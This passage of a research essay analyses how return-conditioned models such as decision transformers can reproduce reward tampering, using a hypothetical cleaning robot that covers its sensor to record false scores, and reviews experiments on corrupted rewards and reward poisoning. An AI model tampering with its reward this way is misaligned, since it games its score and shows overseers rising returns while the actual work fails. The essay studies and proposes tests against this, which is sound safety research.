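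The harm depends entirely on how the robot behaved in the runs with false returns. If the technician had swapped the sensor only on runs with ten clean tiles, a target of 20 would produce ten clean tiles. If the technician had chosen the runs at random, the model would reproduce the robot's usual mixture of good and bad cleaning.

Averaging can reduce this kind of error too. If ESPER puts all 990 two-tile runs in one cluster, their label is

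(900 × 2 + 90 × 20) / 990 ≈ 3.6

which is too high but well below 10. If the old program had run only when the dummy was in place, every episode in its cluster would record 20 and the label would stay there. The guarantee that Yang and colleagues prove for their own method does not cover this case either. It assumes that rewards in the log follow the same probabilities as rewards at deployment, and the technician's dummy is no longer there.

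It is not always obvious whether a recorded action caused a false return. Suppose the technician writes 20 into the log whenever the robot blocks the office door, just to make it move. The technician changes the number, but the robot's recorded action, blocking the door, causes the change. A model trained on that log will block the door when given a target return of 20, and it will get 20 if the technician still responds the same way. If the robot's influence on the technician counts as inappropriate, this fits the definition of reward tampering that Everitt and colleagues use, even though the robot never touches its reward process directly.

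If a log omits the action that inflated the returns, a model trained on it cannot learn that action. For example, a robot might wait at its dock while its software sends a command that inflates the score. If the log records only wheel and brush movements, the model can learn to wait but not to send the command, which is not among the actions it can choose.

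## How does the choice of target return change the risk?

When a log contains tampering that worked, how often a return-conditioned model repeats it depends largely on the target return the operator chooses. In the original cleaning-robot log, the model tampers in 1 percent of episodes with a target of 10 and in all of them with a target of 20. An operator who doesn't know which returns are false needs a rule for choosing a target, and the common rules give very different results.

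*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* lists three rules for choosing the target return. The operator can enter a fixed value that is good enough, or aim for a percentile of the logged returns, such as the best 5 percent. A program can also draw the target at random from the logged returns, with a bias that grows exponentially with the return. As a fourth rule, experimenters often enter a value above any return in the log, hoping for better behaviour than the log contains.

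The table applies these rules to the original log of 10,000 episodes, assuming a perfectly trained model and an exposed sensor.

| Target | Tampering rate | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 1% | 9.92 |
| 10 or more | 9.2% | 9.27 |
| Any return in the top 10% | 9.9% | 9.21 |
| Any return in the top 5% | 18.8% | 8.49 |
| Any return in the top 1% | 90.1% | 2.79 |
| Drawn with an exponential bias | Over 99.7% | About 2 |
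| Exactly 20 | 100% | 2 |
| Above 20 | The log does not determine it | The log does not determine it |

The essay compares a fixed target to a satisficer, a system that settles for a good enough result instead of seeking the best one. But a satisficer normally accepts any result that meets its threshold. Changing the target from "exactly 10" to "10 or more" adds the 90 episodes that record 20 and raises the tampering rate about ninefold.

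The safety of a fixed target depends on how well the operator knows what honest work can achieve. An engineer who knows that the battery lasts for ten tiles would never enter 20 as the target. But if all 100 tampered episodes had recorded 10, they would make up 100 of the 1,090 episodes at that return, or 9.2 percent, and the engineer could not detect the tampering from the battery limit. The choice of target helps most when tampering inflates returns beyond the honest range.

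### Percentiles and quantilizers

The top 5 percent of the log is 500 episodes. It contains the 90 episodes that record 20 and, if a random draw breaks the ties, 410 of the 1,000 that record 10. About four of those 410 are tampered, so the tampering rate is

(90 + 4.1) / 500 ≈ 0.188

A program can follow this rule by picking one of the 500 episodes at random and using its return as the target. The target will then be 20 in 18 percent of deployments and 10 in the rest.

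This makes the model a quantilizer, a system that samples from the best part of some ordinary range of behaviour instead of choosing the single best option. Sampling from the top 5 percent makes each episode at most 20 times as likely as it was in the log, so if 1 percent of the log is tampered, the model tampers in at most 20 percent of episodes. The robot comes close to this limit because nearly all its tampered episodes are in the top 5 percent. If only one episode in 10,000 is tampered, the limit is a much more reassuring 0.2 percent.

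A less strict cut lowers the limit. With a cut at the top 20 percent, the robot's tampering rate is 5 percent, but the model also imitates episodes with fewer clean tiles.

The limit applies to whole episodes that the model reproduces faithfully. A commenter under the essay points out that a series of actions, each sampled from a human-like distribution, can add up to behavior unlike anything in the data. A program that drew a new target at every step might cause this by switching the robot between imitating honest episodes and imitating tampered ones.

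The percentile rule can also be read more literally, so that the program enters only the return at the 95th percentile. In the robot's log that return is 10, and the tampering rate is only 1 percent. This version ignores the 90 episodes with higher returns, but its tampering rate can change abruptly. If slightly more than 500 episodes had a recorded return of 20, the 95th percentile would be 20 and the tampering rate would be 100 percent.

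### An exponential bias toward high returns

Under this rule, the program chooses a return R with a probability proportional to

P(R) × exp(R)

where P(R) is the fraction of the log that records R. An episode that records 20 gets e¹⁰ times the weight of one that records 10, which is about 22,000 times. The 90 tampered episodes at the top therefore outweigh the other 9,910 by several hundred to one.

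The essay shows that this rule is equivalent to a familiar kind of reinforcement learning, in which a developer fine-tunes a model to maximise

average return − KL(new policy, old policy)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. To compute it, take the log of the ratio between each episode's new and old probability, and average this over the episodes that the new policy produces. Let p(τ) be the old probability of an episode τ, R(τ) its return, and Z the sum of p(τ) exp(R(τ)) over all episodes. The objective can then be rewritten as

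log Z − KL(new policy, p(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z)

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are the same. The best policy therefore gives each episode the probability p(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z, which is the exponential rule.

Developers often add such a penalty to keep a model close to its original behaviour, but here it allows tampering in nearly every episode because a target of 20 still scores higher than a target of 10 after the penalty. Imitating only the 90 episodes at 20 makes each of them 111 times as likely as before, so the penalty is log 111, or about 4.7, and the score is 15.3. Imitating the 1,000 episodes at 10 makes each of them 10 times as likely, so the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3, and the score is 7.7.

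The result depends on the units of reward. If each clean tile earned 0.1 instead of 1, the recorded returns would be 2 and 1, while the penalties would stay the same. The scores would then be −2.7 and −1.3, and a model that copied the log would do better than either. The exponential rule would produce tampering in between 3 and 6 percent of episodes. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to choose a scale for the reward, and that choice can determine whether the robot tampers rarely or nearly always.

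The equivalence needs a deterministic environment, because a policy can't control random outcomes. A commenter notes that the exponential weighting causes an optimism bias, in which the agent acts as if the best next state will always follow. The exponential rule would still make the robot pull at the stiff cloth nearly every time, even though the cloth jams in 91 percent of attempts, and the average true return would be 0.18.

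The essay favours the percentile rule and treats the exponential rule as much closer to an ordinary optimiser. The robot's log supports that ranking, although a tampering rate of 18.8 percent is still unsafe.

### Asking for more than the log contains

Chen and colleagues used fixed target returns in the original decision transformer experiments. For the simulated robots, they set targets of 6,000 on HalfCheetah, 3,600 on the one-legged Hopper and 5,000 on the two-legged Walker. On the Atari games Breakout and Pong, they set targets of 90 and 20, roughly the highest returns in the logs. On Qbert and Seaquest, they set targets of 2,500 and 1,450, about five times the highest logged return.

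These were reasonable choices for logs with correct rewards. For the cleaning robot, they would give targets of 20 and 100. Basing the target on the highest logged return steers the model toward the tampered episodes, because that return probably came from successful tampering.

At a target of 100, or even 25, the network has to generalise from the returns in its training data. The nearest are returns of 20, which all come from episodes with a covered sensor. If the network responds to 25 as it does to 20, it will cover the sensor too, and the return-to-go will stay five points above its value in those episodes at every step.

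The essay notes that image and text generators still tend to produce normal-looking pictures and sentences when people give them gibberish, and it presents this as weak evidence that a model in an unfamiliar situation will behave predictably and safely. For the robot, predictable behaviour would not be safe, because the normal behaviour at the highest returns in its log is to cover the sensor.

Targets between 10 and 20 have the same problem, even though they seem modest. No episode has a recorded return of 12, so the log doesn't determine what the model does at that target. Suppose the log-odds of tampering rose linearly with the target, from a tampering rate of 1 percent at 10 to 99 percent at 20. The model would then tamper in about 6 percent of episodes at a target of 12 and in half of them at 15. A different network could switch abruptly to tampering at any target between 10 and 20.

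Chen and colleagues reported that requested and achieved returns were strongly correlated, and that they matched almost exactly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, their model could exceed the best return in the log. Five years later, Yang and Zhang found only a weak response to the target on HalfCheetah, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. Differences in the logs may explain part of the disagreement, since a network gains little from using the return token when the returns in its log span a narrow range.

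Nguyen and colleagues found that performance drops sharply when the target return is above the logged range, though the success on Seaquest seems to be an exception. According to the essay, nearly all tasks probably have a level that a model cannot pass without trying new strategies. The cleaning robot cannot pass ten clean tiles with any strategy.

Nguyen and colleagues also proposed a remedy that gives high-return episodes more weight in training and trains the model to keep choosing the actions from those episodes when the requested return rises above the log's maximum. This makes performance more stable if the highest returns are genuine. On the robot's log, it would teach the model to cover its sensor at a requested return of 25 as well as at 20. Tampering would then be expected at 25, where the model's behaviour is otherwise uncertain.

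### Can one tampered episode change the policy?

In 2022, the essay's author and a commenter disagreed about what happens when a model that learns from its own episodes accidentally finds a way to hack its reward. The author imagined a model that remembers 10,000 episodes and aims for returns in the top 5 percent. In one episode, it happens to hack the reward and gets a far higher return than in any other. A policy that hacked consistently would predict the other 499 of the top 500 episodes very badly, so the author expected the update to make hacking only slightly more likely.

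The commenter replied that one example can be enough. In maze experiments, researchers move the reward to see whether a mouse changes its route after finding the new location once, which would show that it plans with an internal map. A large enough model might learn about its environment this way. As a numerical example, the commenter supposed that returns have so far followed a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and that the model aims for 112 as the 95th percentile. If it then sees a return of 10,000, it should conclude that the distribution varies far more than it thought and that the true 95th percentile is probably closer to 10,000, and its behaviour should change at once.

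(The 95th percentile of that distribution is actually about 125, since 100 + 1.645 × 15 ≈ 125. A return of 112 is near the 79th percentile. The slip doesn't affect the argument.)

The training loss favours the author. If the model gives hacking a probability p in the top 5 percent, its average loss on the choice is

−(1/500) log p − (499/500) log (1 − p)

The loss is smallest at p = 0.002, where it is about 0.014. At p = 0.99 it would be about 4.6, more than 300 times as high. A model that flipped after one episode would fit its own training data extremely badly, and further training would reverse the change. The author replied that the model learns to imitate past episodes with the requested return, not to maximise the chance of obtaining that return. Even if the network plans internally, training favours plans that look like those episodes.

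In the author's design, a program selects the target from the stored returns, so adding one outlier to 10,000 returns moves the 95th percentile by about 0.01 points, whether the outlier is 200 or 10,000. The commenter's reasoning would matter more if the program fitted a normal curve to the returns. A single return of 10,000 would raise the mean to about 101 and the standard deviation to about 100, which would put the curve's 95th percentile at about 266. That is far above the honest returns and far below 10,000, so the network would have no training examples near its target to guide its output.

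The commenter is right about rules that set the target from the highest returns. If the operator always enters the maximum, the target becomes 10,000 after one hacked episode, and every stored episode with that return is a hack. An exponential bias toward high returns would have the same effect, as the author acknowledged. The network might not reliably learn the hack from a single example, but the data would contain no episodes that reached that target without hacking.

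A stronger objection from the commenter is that a hack might let the model hit any requested score exactly, while honest behaviour usually lands above or below it. Suppose the one hacked episode had recorded a return of 125 instead of 10,000. About 66 of the 10,000 honest episodes would also record 125 to the nearest point, so the hack's share at that return would be about 1.5 percent, or 150 times its rate in the memory. Ordinary conditioning produces this effect without any planning. But some logged episode must first have used the hack to reach 125, because imitation training does not reward inventing a more precise version of it.

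The commenter also objected that "probably" is not much of a safety property. The author answered that the word expressed doubt about whether the argument was sound, not a prediction that hacking would sometimes take over suddenly. That is fair, but the argument assumes a network that fits its data well. A single training update can change behaviour on inputs it was not meant to affect, and the formula does not account for the size of these changes. The calculation is therefore evidence that a sudden flip is unlikely under the percentile rule, but it does not rule one out.

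### When the model trains on its own episodes

The model in this exchange was an online decision transformer. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes how the model first trains on a fixed log in the usual way, then acts, stores its new episodes in a memory, and continues training on samples from that memory. Its developers also force some randomness into its actions so that it tries new things. If the sensor is exposed, the model can add new false returns to its own training data.

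One tampered episode has little effect at first, but its influence can compound. Suppose a model's training log starts with 10,000 episodes, one of them tampered. In each round, the model exactly imitates the 500 episodes with the highest returns and adds 1,000 new episodes to the log without deleting any. Assume that tampering always works and always records the highest return.

| Round | Tampered episodes stored at the start | Tampered episodes among the 1,000 new ones |
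|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 27 | 54 |
| 5 | 81 | 162 |
| 6 | 243 | 486 |
| 7 | 729 | 1,000 |

The number of tampered episodes triples each round because every one in the top 500 leads to two more among the 1,000 new episodes. After six rounds, tampered episodes fill the top 500, and from then on the model always tampers. These figures are averages, and the first round has about a 14 percent chance of producing no tampered episodes, which would delay the growth.

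In general, the number of tampered episodes grows by a factor of 1 + n/k per round, where n is the number of new episodes and k is the number that the model imitates. Tampered episodes therefore take over faster when the selection is stricter. If the model imitates the top 100 episodes instead of the top 500, the factor is 11 and the takeover takes two rounds. With the top 2,000, the factor is 1.5 and the takeover takes 19 rounds. If the model imitates the top 5 percent of a growing memory, the selection expands from 500 to 550, 600 and so on, and tampered episodes fill it after eight rounds.

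Selecting episodes by return causes this growth. A commenter points out that a model trained on samples of its own output shouldn't change on average unless it gets new information from the environment. If the model copied all its episodes equally, the expected share of tampering would stay at one in 10,000.

The process is much faster for the cleaning robot because its log already has 90 tampered episodes at the top. The next table compares imitating the 500 episodes with the highest returns with using a fixed target return of 10, again with 1,000 new episodes per round.

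| Round | Tampering rate, top 500 | Average measured return, top 500 | Average true return, top 500 | Tampering rate, fixed target of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 11.7 | 8.5 | 1% |
| 2 | 52.6% | 14.7 | 5.8 | 0.55% |
| 3 | 100% | 19 | 2 | 0.39% |

With the top 500, the measured return rises in every round while the floor gets dirtier, so an operator watching only the return would see steady improvement. With a fixed target of 10, tampering becomes rarer. Nine out of ten new tampered episodes record a return of 20, so they no longer count as examples of a return of 10, while honest episodes keep adding to that group.

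The essay expresses the hope that new behaviours would appear slowly enough for people to notice and discourage them. The growth from a single episode partly supports this. Someone who reviewed 20 random episodes in each round would have about a 4 percent chance of having seen any tampering after the first round and an 80 percent chance after the fourth. Starting with the highest returns, where the tampered episodes are, would work much better if the records show what the robot did. Smaller rounds also give people more chances to intervene. With 100 new episodes per round, the takeover would need 35 rounds instead of six.

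The essay also suggests drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human demonstrations. This keeps honest behaviour in the data, but the episodes with the highest returns may not include any of it. If a memory holds 5,000 original episodes and 5,000 new ones, 500 tampered episodes are still enough to fill the top 5 percent. The safeguard works better if the program selects the best 250 episodes from each half separately. At most half of the selected episodes can then be tampered, as long as the original half contains no tampering.

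Acting in the world can also fail to correct a log that was tampered with from the start. Suppose the deployed robot has a grille over its sensor, and each attempt to cover the sensor ends with two clean tiles and a recorded return of 2. The program stores these failures as examples of a return of 2, so they do not affect what it does at a target of 20, where the 90 old episodes remain the only examples. If each round adds 1,000 episodes, a memory that keeps only the newest 10,000 would lose the old episodes within ten rounds, but a rule that always keeps half the data from the original log could preserve them indefinitely.

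## What have experiments with wrong rewards shown, and what would a direct test look like?

The tampering rates so far are calculations for a perfectly trained model. In the closest experiments, researchers altered the rewards in logs, trained real models on those logs, and measured how well the models did the original task. Decision transformers often still did it well. But the false rewards came from the researchers rather than from tampering, so the results are only indirect evidence about it.

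### Random errors in the rewards

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, altered 30 percent of the rewards in nine logs. Three logs came from simulated walking and hopping robots, three from a robot arm in a simulated kitchen and three from a simulated hand. In some experiments, they replaced the chosen rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, because smaller random errors had little effect on offline learners. In others, they flipped the sign of the chosen rewards. They scored each trained model on the true task, on a scale where 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

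| Method | Random rewards, nine small logs | Flipped signs, nine small logs | Random rewards, three full-size logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 38.9 | 38.9 | 28.7 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 3.8 | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| Robust implicit Q-learning | 34.7 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Decision transformer | 50.9 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 63.5 | 61.5 | 59.0 |

Robust implicit Q-learning is a value-based method (one that estimates future reward) designed for corrupted data. Xu and colleagues propose the Robust Decision Transformer, which, among other changes, replaces outlying rewards with its own predictions. Behaviour cloning has the same score in the first two columns because it never uses rewards.

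On the small logs, an ordinary decision transformer did better than behaviour cloning and much better than conservative Q-learning. Wrong rewards are probably not the main reason conservative Q-learning did so badly, because its average was just as low, at 2.8 and 4.7, when Xu and colleagues corrupted the states or the actions instead. The small logs kept only 10 percent of the episodes from the walking robots and 1 percent of those from the hand, and value-based methods seem to need more data than that. With the full logs of the walking robots, robust implicit Q-learning overtook the decision transformer.

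### Why random errors are a weak test

A return is a sum of many rewards, so random errors partly cancel out. An episode of HalfCheetah, the two-legged running robot, lasts 1,000 steps. Replacing 300 of its rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30 removes about 30 percent of the true return and adds an error with a standard deviation of about 300. Returns on this task are in the thousands, so good episodes mostly still have higher recorded returns than bad ones. Flipping the signs of 30 percent of the rewards leaves, on average, 70 − 30 = 40 percent of the true return. This shrinks good and bad returns by about the same factor, so their order hardly changes.

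Random errors are also unrelated to what the robot did, so they push the factor by which conditioning changes an action's probability, P(R | s, a) / P(R | s), towards 1. If they hid the true rewards completely, the factor would be 1 for every action and the model would copy the log. The worst outcome of purely random errors is therefore roughly behaviour cloning. In the cleaning robot's log, by contrast, conditioning on a return of 20 makes covering the sensor 100 times as likely.

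The tampered log produces this effect with far fewer false rewards. Each of the 90 episodes that record a return of 20 has 18 false rewards, and each of the ten in which the cloth fell off has eight. That makes 1,700 false rewards out of 200,000, or 0.85 percent. Xu and colleagues altered a share about 35 times as large. A model can therefore pass their test easily and still cover its sensor whenever an operator asks for a return of 20.

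Their logs were also too small to include much rare tampering. Each had between 19 and 613 episodes, so tampering with 1 percent of them would have affected six at most.

### When completely wrong rewards make little difference

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced every reward in a log with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents using a decision transformer and four value-based methods. Of the 30 logs they used, 15 recorded walking and hopping robots, and 15 recorded a robot arm doing tasks such as opening a drawer.

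Some agents trained on wrong rewards did better than the policy that produced the log, and a few even beat agents trained on the true rewards. Li and colleagues attribute this to how offline methods work and how people collect logs. Most value-based offline methods are pessimistic: they assign low values to actions that might lead to situations missing from the log. In the hopping robot's logs, an episode stops as soon as the robot falls, so an agent that avoids unfamiliar situations also avoids falling, whatever the rewards are. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct.

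One experiment used a small grid world containing a key, worth +1, and lava, worth −1. The recording stopped early whenever the agent touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic learner treated short recordings as having the lowest possible return, so it preferred the long ones, which ended near the key. It reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, whereas behaviour cloning, which copied good and bad episodes alike, did not.

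The advantage mostly disappeared in HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early. At best, agents trained with wrong rewards usually did about as well as the policy that generated the log.

This explanation does not directly apply to the decision transformer, which has no value estimates to make pessimistic. Li and colleagues gave it a target drawn from the top 10 percent of recorded returns and also fed it the wrong rewards at deployment. They report that it was "mostly insensitive to reward quality" on three logs in which longer episodes had higher true returns. On the robot-arm tasks, its success rate was almost the same with every kind of reward. They suggest this may be because it does not explicitly maximise returns.

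If every reward is zero, every return is zero, so the return token carries no information and the model imitates the logged behavior. Random rewards between 0 and 1 average 0.5 per step, so an episode's return is about half its length in steps, or about 500 for 1,000 steps and 250 for 500 steps. The top 10 percent of these returns therefore belong to the longest episodes. For a hopping robot, the longest episodes are usually the best ones, so the random reward is in effect a reward for not falling.

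Negated rewards should be harmful. The hopping robot earns reward for every step it stays upright, so the highest negated returns go to the episodes where it fell soonest. A model that closely followed a high negated target would also fall quickly. The insensitivity Li and colleagues found therefore looks like evidence against elicitation.

However, each of the three logs came from a single source, either one partly trained policy or random actions. The good and bad episodes in each log therefore differed mainly in luck and small variations in movement, which left little difference in behavior for return conditioning to select. The robot-arm logs are similar, each with ten episodes from a scripted program and 100 from the same program with random noise added to its actions. A model that learns the average action would largely cancel this noise, even if it imitated only the failures.

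Halfcheetah-medium-expert is a better comparison because it mixes logs from a mediocre policy and an expert one. When the rewards are negated, a high return identifies the mediocre policy, much as a return of 20 identifies the covered sensor. On this log, performance fell as the rewards moved further from the true ones. Li and colleagues report this for their methods as a group, so it is only weak evidence about the decision transformer, but it is what we would expect from a model that conditions on the return.

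A survival instinct would not protect the cleaning robot. Its episodes all span 20 tiles, so length does not distinguish good episodes from bad ones, and the log contains 100 examples of covering the sensor. Pessimism helps if someone removes the unwanted behaviour first. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 logs from a safety benchmark, deleting every step that carried a safety cost before training two pessimistic methods. The methods performed about as well as the best specialised safe learners, although the robot-circling tasks remained a problem. The benchmark already labelled the unsafe steps, but an operator with a tampered log may not know which steps to delete.

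### False rewards aimed at one behaviour

Random and deliberate errors can have very different effects even if they change the rewards by the same amount. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) compared the two on six logs of simulated robots in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their attack makes poor behaviour look good and vice versa. They limited its total change to the rewards to the amount caused by flipping the signs of a random 30 percent of them.

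The six scores totaled 488.4 without any attack, 414.3 with random sign flips and 331.4 with the targeted attack. Most of the drop from random flips came from one log of the hopping robot, where the targeted attack was also very harmful. On the other five logs together, random flips reduced the scores by 3.5 percent and the targeted attack by 25 percent. For one walking robot, the score was 80.2 without an attack, 78.7 with random flips and 31.9 with the targeted attack.

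This supports the view that the link between false rewards and behaviour matters more than the number of false rewards. Xu, Gumaste and Singh tested the attack on five learning methods, none of which was return-conditioned. Their attacker also had access to the whole log and chose which behaviour to promote. A robot that tampers promotes whatever it was doing while its sensor was covered, and that behaviour might be harmless.

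How much an attacker must change the rewards to promote a behaviour also depends on the environment. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove this for learners that collect their own data in linear environments, where rewards and transitions depend linearly on a shared set of features. In some of these environments, an attacker can make the learner follow a chosen policy in almost every episode with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. In others, the total change needed grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even if the learner has no defences.

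The difference arises because actions share features. An attacker wants to lower the rewards of every action except those the chosen policy takes, but actions with similar features must have similar rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also approximated more complex environments in this linear form and found that their test predicted which ones were harder to attack. Their proof does not cover the original environments, however.

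Such a limit does little to protect the cleaning robot. The robot can use its cloth to change the rewards without penalty, and a model trained on a fixed log can reproduce the tampering when conditioned on a return that appears mostly in tampered episodes.

### How much do these models use the return token?

Elicitation requires a model whose actions depend on the requested return. Filtered behaviour cloning is a useful comparison because it keeps only the best episodes and learns to copy them without taking returns as input. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) compared it with the decision transformer on nine logs of walking and hopping robots, keeping the 10 percent of episodes with the highest returns for the filtered method. Filtered cloning averaged 78.2, the decision transformer 75.4 and ordinary behaviour cloning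 38.7. On two robot-arm tasks, where the filter kept the successful episodes, filtered cloning had an average success rate of 0.89 and the decision transformer 0.86.

The differences between filtered cloning and the decision transformer are small compared with the variation between training runs, but filtered cloning used about half as many parameters and a third of the training time.

For the walking robots, Omori and colleagues moved each episode's whole return to its last step, so the return-to-go is the same number throughout the episode. They argue that the return token here only marks which episodes are good, so a decision transformer with a high target should closely imitate the best episodes. Their results fit this account. They also trained a decision transformer on the filtered episodes alone, and it did slightly worse on the walking robots, at 72.9, so the original model may have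 learned something useful from the weaker episodes.

The large gap between ordinary cloning and the decision transformer suggests that the return token has an effect, but the transformer also had a larger network and could use earlier steps. Xu, Yang and colleagues isolated the token's effect by training a decision transformer without it. They found that the token mattered more for the walking robots than for the kitchen tasks, which they attribute to the kitchen's sparse rewards, where the return gives the model little information. Sparse rewards do not always make the token unimportant, however. Omori and colleagues also used sparse rewards, but their total returns still differed widely between episodes.

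This and the weak response to the target that Yang and Zhang measured on HalfCheetah suggest that models rely on the token when the log mixes distinct behaviours that differ in return. The choice at the cleaning robot's dock is such a case.

The scores in these benchmarks don't show how precisely a model uses the return token, because a model that distinguishes only good returns from bad and one that distinguishes among good returns would both perform well if the rewards were accurate. On the cleaning robot's log, a decision transformer that treated every return of 10 or more as "good" would cover the sensor in 9.2 percent of episodes, while one that distinguished 20 from 10 would do so every time at a target of 20. Filtered cloning of the best 10 percent would do so in 9.9 percent of episodes.

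### Designing a direct test

None of these experiments trained a return-conditioned model on episodes in which the behaviour policy had tampered with its own reward. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* proposes a related experiment but reports no results. An online decision transformer would start from human demonstrations in several gridworlds, which are simple environments made of square cells. In one, the agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for every tomato that looks watered, but it can make them all look watered by putting a bucket on its head.

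The people who supply the demonstrations would never use the bucket, and researchers would first check that the trained model doesn't use it either. They would then let the model learn from its own episodes and record whether it starts using the bucket and, if so, whether the habit spreads suddenly or slowly. The essay also suggests testing whether such a model discovers a known trick in the Atari game Qbert that gives unlimited points. Both experiments would show how bad behaviour arises from a clean log, but a test of elicitation needs a log that already contains tampering.

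The cleaning robot's task would work well as a gridworld. At every step, the simulator would compute one reward from the sensor, which the cloth can block, and another from the actual state of the floor. The model would receive only the sensor reward.

Scripted robots would generate the logs, so researchers would know which episodes had been tampered with. They could make four logs of 10,000 episodes each, with returns tampered with in 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent of episodes, and keep everything else the same. They would train a decision transformer on each log and run each model at every whole-number target return from 0 to 25.

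Three other learners would serve as controls. The first is the same transformer without return tokens, which is behaviour cloning with the same network size and access to earlier steps. The others are filtered behaviour cloning and a value-based learner such as conservative Q-learning. The table gives the expected share of episodes in which each would cover the sensor if training were perfect.

| Tampered share of log | Cloning without returns | Filtered cloning, top 10% | Decision transformer, target 10 | Decision transformer, target 20 | Value-based learner |
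|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | The log does not determine it | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.9% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 91% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The value-based learner would choose covering because its average recorded return is 19, though a real one might be too pessimistic to choose it with only ten examples in the log. The decision transformer might also fail to learn from so few examples. The row for 0.1 percent would show where each method stops responding.

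The main result would be a chart of the average recorded return and the average true return against the target. If the calculation is right, both lines should follow the target closely for targets up to 10, where the log has plenty of honest episodes. At a target of 20, the recorded return should be about 19 and the true return about 2. If the chart showed only the recorded return, the model would seem to follow the target at 20 as well.

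One more log would help separate the effect of tampering from that of error. Every episode has 20 rewards, so a program can swap the reward sequences between the 90 episodes with a recorded return of 20 and 90 episodes drawn at random from the whole log. The log would still contain the same recorded returns, but a return of 20 would no longer be connected to the cloth. At a target of 20, the covering rate should fall from 100 percent to about 1 percent.

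A direct test needs many runs because some of the expected rates are low. If the true covering rate were 1 percent, there would be a 74 percent chance of seeing no tampering in the 30 runs per target that Yang and Zhang used. A thousand runs would yield about ten cases, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Researchers should also repeat the training several times, since two networks trained on the same log may behave differently at targets absent from the log.

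### Which results would count for or against elicitation

With 1 percent tampering, the clearest evidence for elicitation would be a covering rate near 100 percent at a target of 20 and near 1 percent at a target of 10. The rate at 20 should also drop to about 1 percent after the reward sequences are exchanged. If the rate at 20 before the exchange were still near 100 percent with only 0.1 percent tampering, that would show that the rarity of tampering offers little protection in practice.

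The result would count against elicitation if the model covered its sensor no more often at a target of 20 than the transformer without returns, but still responded to honest targets, cleaning about two tiles at a target of 2 and about ten at a target of 10. Without that check, a low covering rate might only mean that the model ignores the return token everywhere. The most reassuring outcome would be a model that cleans ten tiles at a target of 20, because it would have learned that higher targets call for more scrubbing and applied this rule even where the log contradicts it.

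If the model covered its sensor about 10 percent of the time when the target return was 20, that would suggest it treats high returns as one group, as filtered cloning does. The high target would still elicit covering, at ten times the rate in the log, but much less often than the formula predicts. If the model covered its sensor often at every target, including 2, the cause would have to be something other than the requested return, such as poor training.

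A positive result in the simplest gridworld would not be very surprising, because the network mainly has to fit a clear pattern in its data. Harder versions would be more informative. The robot might have to pull the cloth in ten small movements spread over the episode, so that no single choice separates tampered from honest behaviour. The insensitivity that Li and colleagues found gives some reason to expect a weaker effect in that version. Other versions could use the stiff cloth that usually jams, or train in several buildings and test in a new one. None of them would establish whether the effect occurs in language models, which learn from far more varied records.

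### What a look inside the network could add

Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a trained network, could show why a model in this test drives over dirty tiles after covering its sensor. One possible cause is the return-to-go, which is 18 before the third tile. Another is the history, which shows that the sensor is covered.

Researchers could separate the effect of the return token from that of the history by running the network twice, once with a return-to-go of 18 and once with 8, and copying the internal values for the return token from the second run into the first. If the robot still drives over the tile, the history is probably responsible. The log gives some reason to expect this, since the robot scrubbed only two tiles in every tampered episode, including those that recorded 10. In that case, an operator who noticed the covered sensor and lowered the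 target halfway through an episode might find that the robot still did not clean.

A very small transformer would allow a more detailed analysis because, with one layer and no normalisation steps, the network's score for each action is a sum of contributions from its parts. Researchers could measure how much the return token adds to the scores for covering the sensor and for driving away from the dock, and how these amounts change between targets of 10 and 20. The log has no episodes in that range, so these measurements would help explain whether the model switches gradually or abruptly, and why.

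A simpler check could help even when nobody has identified the tampered episodes in a log. Without running the robot, an operator can enter every possible target at the starting state and compare the probabilities the network gives each action. For the cleaning robot, the probability of pulling the cloth would jump at some target between 10 and 20. The operator would then know which action to examine before anyone deploys the model at that target. Such a jump doesn't prove tampering, because a target can also make the right action much more likely, as a target of success does for picking up the key in the key-and-door task used by Chen and colleagues.

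## Do language models trained on scored or hacked examples show the same effect?

Language models can follow a requested score, much as a decision transformer follows a target return, and they can also learn to hack from their training examples. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. The models that received a score as input learned from untampered scores, and the models trained on hacked solutions received no score. The results therefore support parts of the argument about the cleaning robot but don't test the whole argument.

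### How a score becomes part of the text

A language model writes by predicting one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. To condition it on a score, developers first score each training text, for example with a program that rates how offensive it is. They group the scores into bins and put a special token in front of each text to mark its bin. The model then trains in the usual way and learns what kind of writing follows each of these tokens. At deployment, the operator puts the token for the best-scoring bin in front of the prompt.

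Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, treat the text so far as the state and each token the model writes as an action. They point out that the task is deterministic, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. If the scorer is consistent, a high score therefore can't come from luck, as it could when the robot pulled at the stiff cloth.

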